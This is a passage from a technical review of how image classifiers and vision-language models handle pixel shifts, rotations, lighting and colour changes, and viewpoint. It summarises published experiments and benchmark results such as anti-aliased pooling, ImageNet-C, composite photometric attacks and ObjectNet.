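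where K is a constant. A shift does not change the total on the left, so it does not change the total of the kept values either. When the condition fails, invariance is certain only for shifts by a multiple of the network's whole subsampling factor. For one of the tested networks, InceptionResNetV2, that factor is 60 in each direction, which leaves one shift in 3,600.

Two experiments support this explanation. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the feature maps at different depths of each network. Near the input, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth as subsampling and nonlinear steps accumulated. They also trained a small CIFAR-10 network with no subsampling. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about 80% accurate, as was the same design with subsampling in terms of accuracy. Removing subsampling takes too much computation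 for large images.

Subsampling can also help by shrinking shifts. A four-pixel shift in the image becomes a one-pixel shift in a map subsampled by four, which is useful if the last layers treat each position differently instead of summing over positions. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that the benefit depends on how similar neighbouring values are. Their networks used max-pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its maximum. They shifted CIFAR-10 images by up to 10 pixels and scored how closely the network's outputs before and after the shift agreed, with 1 as the highest score. With windows five pixels wide, subsampling by a factor of eight raised the score from 0.62 to 0.79. With windows two pixels wide, it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.61. Wide windows, like blurring, make neighbouring values more alike before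 the network discards some of them, but they also reduced accuracy on new images.

### Invariance to shifts of familiar pictures

Azulay and Weiss's second explanation is that data augmentation encourages networks to ignore small shifts only in the training images. Networks usually train on random crops, so they are as likely to receive an image as a copy of it shifted by one pixel. But ImageNet photographs are very similar in composition. For instance, nearly every picture in the category "Tibetan terrier" is a centred close-up of the dog's face.

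Azulay and Weiss used ResNet-50 features to measure how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for photographs with the closest matches, but it did nearly 30% of the time for those with the poorest matches. This happened even though the test moved the crop in the same way that training does.

Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence predicted which images were stable, though apparently less well than the images' resemblance to the training set did. Lower confidence on unusual photographs therefore may not fully explain why small changes alter their labels. Their CIFAR-10 experiment is stronger evidence that resemblance to the training set matters, because it changed the training itself. They trained one network on shrunken, shifted copies of the images and another on enlarged, cropped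 ones, and each kind of training helped mainly with test images of the same kind. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on images with black corners did worse on images with mirrored corners.

### Blurring inside the network

Max-pooling first takes the maximum over a window at every position, which preserves equivariance, and then discards every second result, which breaks it. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) inserted a blur between these two steps.

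His example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max-pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Taking the maximum at every position instead gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring this with (1, 2, 1)/4 and keeping every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after the shift. These two results differ much less than the two from ordinary max-pooling.

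Zhang measured consistency as the probability that two random shifts of the same image receive the same label. These are his results for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, using shifts that wrap around the image edges.

| Width of blur | Consistency, no augmentation | Accuracy on shifted images, no augmentation | Consistency, with augmentation | Accuracy on shifted images, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
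| None | 88.1% | 87.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 91.4% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 92.6% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| 7 | 98.1% | 93.0% | 98.8% | 93.2% |

Blurring improved both consistency and accuracy on shifted images without augmentation, but with augmentation it improved consistency and slightly reduced accuracy on shifted images. On ImageNet, the five-pixel blur raised the consistency of a ResNet-50 by 2.1 points, and the blurs raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Although intended for shifts, the five-pixel blur also cut the network's average error on artificially corrupted photographs from 60.6% to 58.1%, with larger gains for noise than for most other corruptions. Zhang left robustness to adversarial examples in general for future work.

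In a later revision of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks. A one-pixel shift still changed the predicted label about 15% of the time for shrunken photographs, and up to 20% of the time for unusual photographs in the crop test. They pointed out that the proof about smooth maps covers only one layer. Between layers, networks apply nonlinear steps, which can create new fine detail after the blur. In their example, blurring and subsampling turn a single bright pixel into 0, 4, 4, 0 at one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 at the next. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

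Networks could in principle learn to blur, but *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) showed that common designs prevent this in some places. A filter one pixel wide cannot average neighbouring values whatever its weights, so more augmentation cannot fix the problem. ResNets use such filters to subsample the shortcut that carries each block's input past the block. Adding blurs only where the network could not learn them gave higher accuracy than Zhang's design on both ordinary and corrupted photographs. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) replaced the blur with a filter that removes exactly the frequencies that would alias. A single pooling layer of this kind is equivariant to shifts, but a stack of several may not be.

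### Cyclic and realistic shifts

Later designs achieved exact invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. One family keeps values based on their content instead of their position. In the row 0, 1, 0, 1, the options are 0, 0 and 1, 1, and a rule that keeps the set with the larger total selects 1, 1 both before and after the shift. The alias-free convolutional network uses polynomials as its nonlinear steps. A polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies, which a filter can remove before they alias.

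Unlike a cyclic shift, a slight turn of the camera removes a strip of the scene from one side of the picture and adds a new strip at the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this kind of shift by resizing photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224 by 224 crop within them. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every crop.

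Shifman and Weiss checked whether each shift changed the predicted label. They also tested its effect on the representation, the list of several hundred or more numbers that a network computes before choosing a label. Other programs often use this list as their input. They searched 1,300 images of the same class for the one with the closest representation to the photograph's, and checked whether the same image was still closest after the shift.

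Two of the models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, came from very large training runs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP was trained to match two billion images with their captions. The table gives the share of images that kept their label or their nearest neighbour under a one-pixel shift. The worst shift is the most damaging one available for each image. OpenCLIP's accuracy comes from a vote among similar images, so it is not comparable with the other models' accuracies.

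| Model | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 94.50% | 86.45% | 75.96% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 97.92% | 94.35% | 86.33% | 65.58% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 94.44% | 85.37% | 81.98% | 57.01% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 97.60% | 93.45% | 84.77% | 62.42% |
| Alias-free network | 74.91% | 99.05% | 97.28% | 96.46% | 89.77% |

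Training on huge datasets did not remove the problem, as DINOv2 was no more stable than ConvNeXt-L, which had standard supervised training on ImageNet. The alias-free network was the most stable. It scored perfectly under cyclic shifts, but under realistic shifts, the worst one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour of about one image in ten. Larger shifts changed more outputs. With shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 predicted the same label for 84.16% of images and kept the same nearest neighbour for 26.91%.

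A changed nearest neighbour shows that the representation moved, but not that it moved far. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class, so two of them may be almost equally close to the test image, and a tiny movement of the representation can then change which one is nearest. Still, a program that searches for similar images would return a different picture after an imperceptible shift.

### Choosing a crop by its content

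Shifman and Weiss also proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method takes every crop of a fixed size from the image, computes a score for each from its pixels, and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. After a one-pixel shift, the image still contains nearly all the same crops. If the same crop scores highest again, the classifier receives the same pixels, so its output is the same.

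The score does not need to find the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers and takes the remainder after division. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to bright or dark blobs.

The winner changes only if it lies at the edge, where a shift can remove crops or bring in new ones. For an image n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the probability that every shift leads to the same crop is at least

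((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91%. It is the number of crop positions that all the shifted versions share, divided by the number that occur in at least one version. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it falls to 42%.

The formula assumes that the highest score is equally likely to fall at any position, which Shifman and Weiss did not prove for their two scores. It gives a probability over images, so it does not certify any particular image. In the experiments, the method did better than the formula implies. With the Mexican hat score, DINOv2 kept the same nearest neighbour under the worst one-pixel shift on 95.14% of images, up from 62.42%, and the same label on 98.78%, up from 93.45%.

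The method gives the classifier only 39% of the picture's area, and accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43% for DINOv2 and from 83.47% to 78.93% for ConvNeXt-L. For cyclic shifts, the crops can wrap around the edges, so every shifted version contains the same set of crops and the output never changes. DINOv2 then scored 83.93%, almost as much as without the method. Both versions handle only whole-pixel shifts, but real camera movement usually also shifts the image by a fraction of a pixel.

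### Vision-language models

Many newer systems take a picture and a written question and reply in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested how often the answers of these vision-language models change. Among other changes, they shifted pictures cyclically by up to 16 pixels to either side and rotated them by 30° each way, enlarging the canvas so that nothing was cut off. The questions had short fixed answers, such as yes or no.

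They reported the share of altered images that changed the answer and the share of original images with at least one alteration that changed it. The results below are for NaturalBench, a set of deliberately tricky questions about ordinary photographs. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from the first 560 images in NaturalBench.

| Model | Answers changed, shifts | Pictures affected, shifts | Answers changed, rotations | Pictures affected, rotations |
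|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 16% | 27% |

Each picture had eight shifted versions. If GPT-4o's answer had changed independently on each version, about 49% of pictures (1 − 0.92⁸) would have had at least one changed answer. Only 19% did, so the changes were concentrated on a minority of pictures.

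These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. A cyclic shift can cut an object at the image's edge in two, and some answers depend on direction, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. When Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out the questions that depend on direction, rotation still changed many answers to the other questions. Hosted models' answers can also vary a little between identical requests. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how stable current systems are.

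### Labelling a rotated picture and noticing the rotation

Other recent tests measure whether models can identify the rotation itself, which is a different skill from labelling rotated pictures consistently. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a picture has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. A model whose internal representation was perfectly invariant to rotation would give every rotated picture the same label as the upright one, but it could only guess the angle and would be right a quarter of the time. A low score on *RotBench* is therefore no evidence that a model's labels change when pictures are rotated.

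Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave models a naming task and a rotation task with the same images. Each trial used a pair of pictures, the second rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. In the naming task, the model chose the main object from seven options, so guessing would score about 14%. In the rotation task, it judged whether rotating the first picture could produce the second, so guessing would score 50%.

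| Model | Photographs, naming | Photographs, rotation | Sketches, naming | Sketches, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.50% | 94.50% | 92.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.67% | 97.50% | 86.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.67% | 96.50% | 57.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.25% | 96.50% | 50.42% |

Qwen3-VL-8B named every photographed object correctly but answered "no" to almost every question about rotation. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a lack of geometric reasoning, and the comparison is useful evidence for that. It is weaker evidence that the models label rotated objects reliably, because the first picture in each pair was upright and a model could name the object from that picture alone.

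The rotation task was harder with unfamiliar shapes that are hard to name. GPT-5.2 had a near-perfect score on photographs, but it recognised only 70% of the true rotations when handwritten characters from 50 scripts were turned by 10° to 90°. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 55% of these.

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, trained a small classifier on the output of each layer of image models to tell a rotated object from its mirror image. This is possible only if the layer retains information about the object's pose. Models trained without class labels, including DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, retained more of this information than a transformer trained on labels. The information was usually strongest in the middle layers and often weakened towards the final layers. Losing it may be harmless or even useful in a model built to name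 objects, because an object's name does not depend on its pose.

*What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patch's position in the image can also be recovered from DINOv2 and DINOv3 features, regardless of the image's content. This positional information may contribute to the unstable nearest neighbours that Shifman and Weiss found, though neither study tested the connection.

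### Consistently wrong labels

Answers that stay the same under visual changes are more often right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all NaturalBench questions correctly, and 88% of those on which its answer didn't change. On the other 12% of those questions, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

Consistency doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct, so a classifier that always outputs "horse" scores 100%, and a shift that corrects a mistake counts as a failure. Consistency is informative about accuracy on the shifted images only when combined with accuracy on the unchanged ones. The two accuracies can differ by at most the share of predicted labels that change. DINOv2 changed its label on 2.40% of images under a random one-pixel shift. If its accuracy of 84.11% applies to the same images, its accuracy on the shifted ones is between 81.71% and 86.51%. The alias-free network was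 more consistent, changing only 0.95% of labels, but by the same calculation its accuracy on shifted images would be between 73.96% and 75.86%.

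## Tests with changed lighting, colour and viewpoint

Rotations and shifts move a picture's content without changing its lighting. The simplest model of a lighting change applies one formula to every pixel. Multiplying every pixel by the same number is a fair model of a lamp that gets brighter or dimmer without moving. If the light doubles, the sensor receives twice as much at every point. Image files store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so each stored value grows by a factor of about 1.37, up to the maximum of 1. Adding the same number to every pixel is closer to haze or stray light, which lifts dark areas as much as bright ones.

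### Editing hue, saturation, brightness and contrast

Software usually changes colours by converting each pixel's red, green and blue levels into hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for a vivid colour, and value is the largest of the three original levels. In 2018, Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran shifted hue and saturation at random and left value unchanged. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), which studies such edits in combination, reports that this reduced one network's accuracy by up to 88%.

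| Edit | Formula | Allowed δ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | hue + δ | −π to π |
| Saturation | saturation × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | pixel + δ | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | pixel × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 |

Values outside the valid range are set to its nearest end. The brightness limit is 51 of the 255 steps in an image file, more than six times the usual ℓ∞ limit of eight. The contrast range is modest compared with everyday changes in lighting. With the 2.2th root above, it corresponds to between about half and 1.8 times the original light.

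The hue range covers the whole colour wheel, so a lemon can turn blue. Ordinary coloured light does not do this. An orange lamp weakens the blue in every part of a scene, whereas half a turn of the wheel makes red things cyan and cyan things red. Hue edits therefore test how much a classifier relies on colour, but are a poor test of how it handles changes in lighting.

For each edit, the attack runs a gradient search of ten steps from a random δ:

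δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ) )

α is the step size, and "clip" keeps δ within its range. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet under each edit separately. The rotations are at most 10°. One network had standard training, another had adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball, and the third had the training that Hsiung and colleagues designed to match their attack.

| Accuracy | Standard training | ℓ∞ training | Matched training |
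|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Saturation | 72.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Brightness | 69.2% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| Contrast | 71.8% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Rotation | 68.2% | 51.0% | 56.5% |

Apart from hue, no single edit lowered the standard network's accuracy by more than eight points. The standard network was more accurate than the specially trained one on everything except hue, where the two were level.

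### Choosing the order of the edits

Applying several edits to one image changes the results, and so does the order of the edits. For example, if a grey pixel has a value of 0.5, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Five edits have 120 possible orders and six have 720, too many to try on every image.

Hsiung and colleagues replace the choice of an order with a table of weights Z, which a search can adjust gradually. Row i stands for the i-th step, column j for the j-th edit, and every row and column adds up to 1. At each step the method applies every edit to the current image and blends the results:

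xᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ · Aⱼ(xᵢ₋₁)

Aⱼ is the j-th edit and x₀ is the original image. Suppose the weights favour brightening first, with 0.7 for brightness and 0.3 for contrast in the first step and the reverse in the second. The grey pixel becomes 0.685 after one step and 0.889 after two, between the results of the two pure orders. The blended image varies smoothly with the weights, so the method can compute how the network's loss depends on each weight. It raises the weights that increase the loss, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each row and column again adds up to about 1. An assignment algorithm then converts the weights into an order with one edit per step. The attack repeats this up to five times.

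The standard ImageNet network scored 31.2% with all five edits applied in random order and 20.6% with the order chosen by this method. A tester who fixes one order will therefore overrate the network.

For one fixed order of the five edits, Hsiung and colleagues report that gradient steps from five starting points fooled CIFAR-10 networks more often than a grid search did, with far less computation. A grid over five parameters has to be coarse to keep the computation manageable. In the searches for rotations and shifts, by contrast, following the gradient did hardly better than a random draw.

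### Gains from matched training

The matched training is adversarial training on these five edits combined with an ℓ∞ perturbation. It starts from a network already trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, because training from scratch was unstable. The next table shows results as the edits are added one at a time, again for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Accuracy under the combined attack | Standard training | Matched training |
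|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| + brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| + ℓ∞ perturbation | 0.0% | 11.8% |

Matched training helps only when several edits are combined. Compared with the standard network, it raised accuracy by about 18 points under all five edits together but lowered it by 16 points on unchanged photographs. Hsiung and colleagues report larger gains on ImageNet, of 28 to 37 points under the five edits, but they compare against networks with ℓ∞ training, which did worse than the standard network here. A user who expects ordinary photographs with an occasional colour shift would be better off with the standard network. Much of the lost accuracy probably comes from the ℓ∞ training, since the network with only that training scored 62.4% on unchanged images. Hsiung and colleagues did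 not train a network on the five edits without ℓ∞ training, so their work does not show how much accuracy is lost by training for photometric robustness alone.

They tested whether the search during training was worth the extra computation. For CIFAR-10, they made a training set of images with random edits in random order and ran ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training on it, from the same kind of starting network. Accuracy under the five edits in their chosen order was 47.5%, versus 67.8% with the search. This fits the earlier results for rotations, where training on the worst of ten copies did better than training on random ones. But the search takes a lot of computation, and training the ImageNet network took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

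Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks by their robustness to the composite attack and to a standard ℓ∞ attack. The correlations between the composite and ℓ∞ rankings were 0.36 and 0.38 for the two ways of ordering the edits (1 would mean identical rankings). Hsiung and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ tests give an incomplete picture. This is plausible, but the correlations support it only weakly. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.38 could easily arise by chance, and the correlation between the composite attack's own rankings under random and chosen orders was even lower, at 0.16.

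### A brightness change of up to 40%

Li and colleagues report a much larger fall. In describing the threat, they say that an attacker who randomly changes brightness by up to 40% lowers an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. They cite their main results table for this, but the figure there is 19.6%, or 18.4% for a stronger attack. The difference between 21.8% and 19.6% is 11 of the 500 test photographs. The higher figure may come from one of their runs with fewer random draws.

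The word "random" is more misleading than the discrepancy, because the attack draws 100 brightness changes for each photograph and counts the photograph as wrong if any of them causes an error. The 19.6% therefore estimates worst-case accuracy, not accuracy under a single random change. The test also lets pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1, so a pixel of 0.9 can become 1.3, which no ordinary image file can store. It is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy comes from such inputs. Hsiung and colleagues kept pixels in range, allowed half as large a change, and saw a fall of only seven points.

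The same test lowered accuracy less on smaller images. A CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 44.4% under brightness changes of up to 40%, while an MNIST classifier's fell only from 98.6% to 96.6% under changes of up to 50%. Adding contrast changes of up to 40% lowered ImageNet accuracy to 1.2%. The stronger attack, which favours settings near the ends of the range and then adjusts them step by step, reduced it to zero.

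Robustness to brightness changes is easy to gain. Li and colleagues trained networks on randomly brightened and darkened images, with a penalty for inconsistent outputs, and combined the predictions on many such copies of each input into a consensus. On ImageNet, accuracy was 72.2% on unchanged photographs and 70.4% under the worst of 100 brightness changes. Most of this robustness can be proved.

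### ImageNet-C and its average

Attacks like these are designed to find failures of one network, whereas a fixed test suite uses the same altered pictures for every network, which makes results easy to compare. The most widely used suite is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

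- Three kinds are noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the graininess of dim pictures) and impulse noise (which sets scattered pixels to extreme values).
- Four are blurs, from poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming.
- Four go under the name of weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- The last four are digital: contrast, elastic distortion, enlarged pixels and JPEG compression.

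Only brightness and contrast are photometric transformations with a simple formula. Fog comes close, since it washes out the colours, but it adds a cloudy pattern that varies across the picture. Four extra corruptions, meant for tuning, include a change of saturation and one more kind of noise. Each severity level is a fixed setting in the software:

| Corruption | What it does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
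|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel | σ = 0.08 | σ = 0.38 |
| Brightness | adds b to the value of every pixel | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
| Contrast | multiplies each pixel's distance from the image's mean by c | c = 0.4 | c = 0.05 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich picked these settings by hand, and two corruptions at the same level need not be equally hard for a classifier. The suite brightens photographs but never darkens them. Its mildest contrast change is stronger than any Hsiung and colleagues allowed.

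The usual score is the mean corruption error. For each of 15 corruptions, the network's error is summed over five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, to adjust for difficulty. The score is the average of the 15 results. Three of the corruptions are noise, and two, brightness and contrast, are simple photometric changes. If a new training method lowers the relative error by ten points on each kind of noise and raises it by ten points on both brightness and contrast, with no other changes, the average improves by 10/15 of a point even though the network has become worse at handling changes in lighting. Such opposite changes do occur, since training on noise can harm accuracy under fog and low contrast.

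Li and colleagues trained a network on combined blur, brightness, contrast and translation changes and tested it on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Its average score was 21.9%, against 18.3% for a standard network and 25.7% for AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of randomly edited copies of each image. It is unclear from these averages whether the 3.6-point gain over the standard network came only from the blur and contrast changes it had trained on or also from snow and noise.

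### Colour changes and the size of the training set

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They made one random change to the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness of each ImageNet validation photograph, without searching for changes that would fool the model. The score is the share of initially correct classifications that became wrong after the change, so lower is better.

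Hue could shift to any point on the colour wheel, and the factors for saturation and contrast ran from 0.1 to 1.9, a much wider range than Hsiung and colleagues used. The brightness range is less certain. The printed formula adds a number between 0.3 and 1.7 to every pixel, which would turn half of all photographs completely white. But the best model lost only 4% of its correct labels, which would be impossible with so many blank images. The software probably subtracted 1 from the number before adding it, or multiplied by it.

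| Model | Training images | Accuracy, unchanged | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.0% | 14.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 80.3% | 18.8% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 14 million | 85.7% | 7.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million | 80.9% | 7.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2, giant | 142 million | 86.7% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
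| SigLIP-B/16 | 22 billion | 73.2% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 16.1% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer trained with ordinary supervision, and SigLIP was trained to match images with captions. For nearly all the models, changes in saturation and contrast did little harm despite their wide ranges, while changes in hue and brightness did several times as much.

ImageNet-C results can be a poor guide to how well a classifier handles changes in lighting and colour. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have almost equal accuracy on unchanged photographs. On ImageNet-C with the four extra corruptions included, ResNet-50 lost 39.3% of its accuracy and ViT-B/16 lost 25.1%. Averaged over the four photometric changes, however, ResNet-50 lost 7.4% of its correct labels and ViT-B/16 lost 11.6%. Zimmerli and colleagues pooled all 19 corruptions at each severity, so the effect of noise on their ImageNet-C results cannot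 be separated from that of the other corruptions.

More training data did not by itself make models robust to these changes. SigLIP-B/16 was trained on about 155 times as many images as the small DINOv2 but lost about twice as many labels. Among caption-trained ViT-L/14 models, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2.5 billion images, selected the same way, reduced the average loss only from 10.3% to 9.3%. The average loss was 6.5% with a set of 2 billion images that was filtered differently.

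Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted a line to the results of all 36 models on six groups of tests, most of which don't involve light. In this fit, models trained on ten times as much data had a failure rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, and once the fit included model size, that difference shrank to 0.5 points, while models ten times as large had a failure rate 12.5 points lower. The fit cannot show that size is the cause, because the models also differ in design, training and data. The two DINOv2 models are a closer comparison because they share a training set. The giant one has 50 times as many parameters as the small one, and its average loss was 1.9%, compared with 4.9% for the small one.

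DINOv2's low scores may be partly due to its training, which rewards the model for giving similar representations to copies of a picture with altered colours. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, also trained on colour-altered copies, though with only 1.2 million images, and lost 10.7% of its labels on average.

Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent coloured polygons. The networks coped well with polygons of new shapes, numbers and orientations, but much less well with new colours. The polygons cover parts of the picture without transforming it, so this is only indirect evidence about transformations, but it suggests that networks learn to ignore changes of shape and changes of colour separately.

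### Learned models of weather and lighting

No short formula describes how snowfall, dusk or rain on a lens changes a picture. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas proposed learning such changes from photographs. Their "model of natural variation" is a second neural network G that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers δ and returns a new picture G(x, δ). G is used in the same way as T(x; θ) for a rotation, but doesn't have to be written by hand.

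An image-translation network can be trained on two sets of pictures taken in different conditions, such as day and night. The two sets need not show the same scenes. The network learns to split a picture into a code for its content and a code for its style. Combining the content code of a daytime picture with a new style code δ produces a night version, and different values of δ produce different night versions.

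Robey and colleagues trained the classifier on such pictures, choosing δ in three ways: at random, as the worst of several random values, or by gradient search. For rotations, the corresponding methods are data augmentation, worst-of-ten training and gradient-based adversarial training. Robey and colleagues' classifiers handled the natural changes in street signs, house numbers and ImageNet photographs better than networks with standard or norm-bounded training.

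The search can produce only the kinds of variation that G has learned. If G's training pictures contain only light snow, the search will never produce a blizzard. G can also damage the content, for example by blurring the number on a sign, and the classifier then learns from a wrong label. Unlike an angle of 30°, which means the same to every reader, δ has no unit, so a limit of 1 on a style code is meaningful only for a particular G.

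Eric Wong and Zico Kolter addressed part of this problem in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, also from 2020. They trained their generator on pairs of the same image before and after a change, so they could measure how closely its outputs matched real changed images it had not seen. One of their datasets has indoor scenes photographed under 25 lighting directions. Pairs like these are much harder to collect than separate sets of day and night pictures.

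### Moving the lamp or the camera in a rendered scene

A lamp that moves changes every surface differently. For a matt surface, the light that reaches the camera from a point is approximately

ρ · E · max(0, cos α)

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, E is the strength of the lamp at that point, and α is the angle between the direction of the lamp and the perpendicular to the surface. Making the lamp stronger multiplies the whole picture by one factor. Moving it changes α by a different amount on each surface and shifts the shadows, so no single factor reproduces the effect. Moving the camera goes further still, because it reveals surfaces that the original picture does not contain. Computer graphics can do both exactly, given a three-dimensional model of the object.

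In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues searched for object poses that made Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, give a wrong label. They assembled three-dimensional models of 30 familiar objects, such as a school bus, which classifiers recognised in their usual poses. Six parameters set each pose, three for position and three for rotation.

The network misclassified objects in 97% of the pose space. This figure cannot be compared directly with the results for flat rotations of up to 30°, because it is an error rate over random poses of every kind, including a bus seen from below or lying on its roof. Alcorn and colleagues also found errors after turns of around ten degrees from familiar poses.

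Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4% also fooled a ResNet-50, and 75.5% fooled YOLOv3, an object detector with a different training set. This overlap would be expected if the networks fail because photographs rarely show such poses. Adding the poses that caused errors to the training set helped little with other objects of the same classes.

In *Small In-Distribution Changes in 3D Perspective and Lighting Fool Both CNNs and Transformers* (2021), Spandan Madan and colleagues asked whether networks still fail when the training set has no such gaps. They rendered half a million training images, with camera and lamp settings spread evenly over the same ranges as in the test images. Then they started from correctly labelled images and searched for nearby settings that caused errors. The search, which needs no gradients, samples candidate settings from a distribution, keeps those on which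 the network does worst, refits the distribution to them and samples again.

The search found an error for 71% of the images after changing the camera settings by less than 3.6%, and for 33% after changing the lighting by less than 11.6%. The altered images lie within the range of the training set, so unfamiliar poses cannot explain these errors. Madan and colleagues think that the subsampling that makes networks sensitive to one-pixel shifts cannot explain them either. Azulay and Weiss had attributed instability partly to similarity among training photographs, but the results on rendered scenes suggest that variety alone does not fully remove it, at least with half a million images.

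### Photographs taken to instructions

Some errors on rendered objects may come from their simplified surfaces and backgrounds. In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues avoided this problem with ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 new photographs. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly varied instructions on how to turn each object, where in the home to place it and what angle to photograph it from. Chairs, for example, did not always stand upright on a floor. Of the 313 kinds of object, 113 also occur in ImageNet, and on these the classifiers of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

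That gap has since narrowed greatly, and the original loss of 40 points is no longer typical of the best models. In 2022, Jiahui Yu and colleagues reported 82.7% on ObjectNet and 86.3% on ImageNet for CoCa, a large model trained on pictures and captions. The two tests use different classes, so viewpoint may still matter despite the similar scores.

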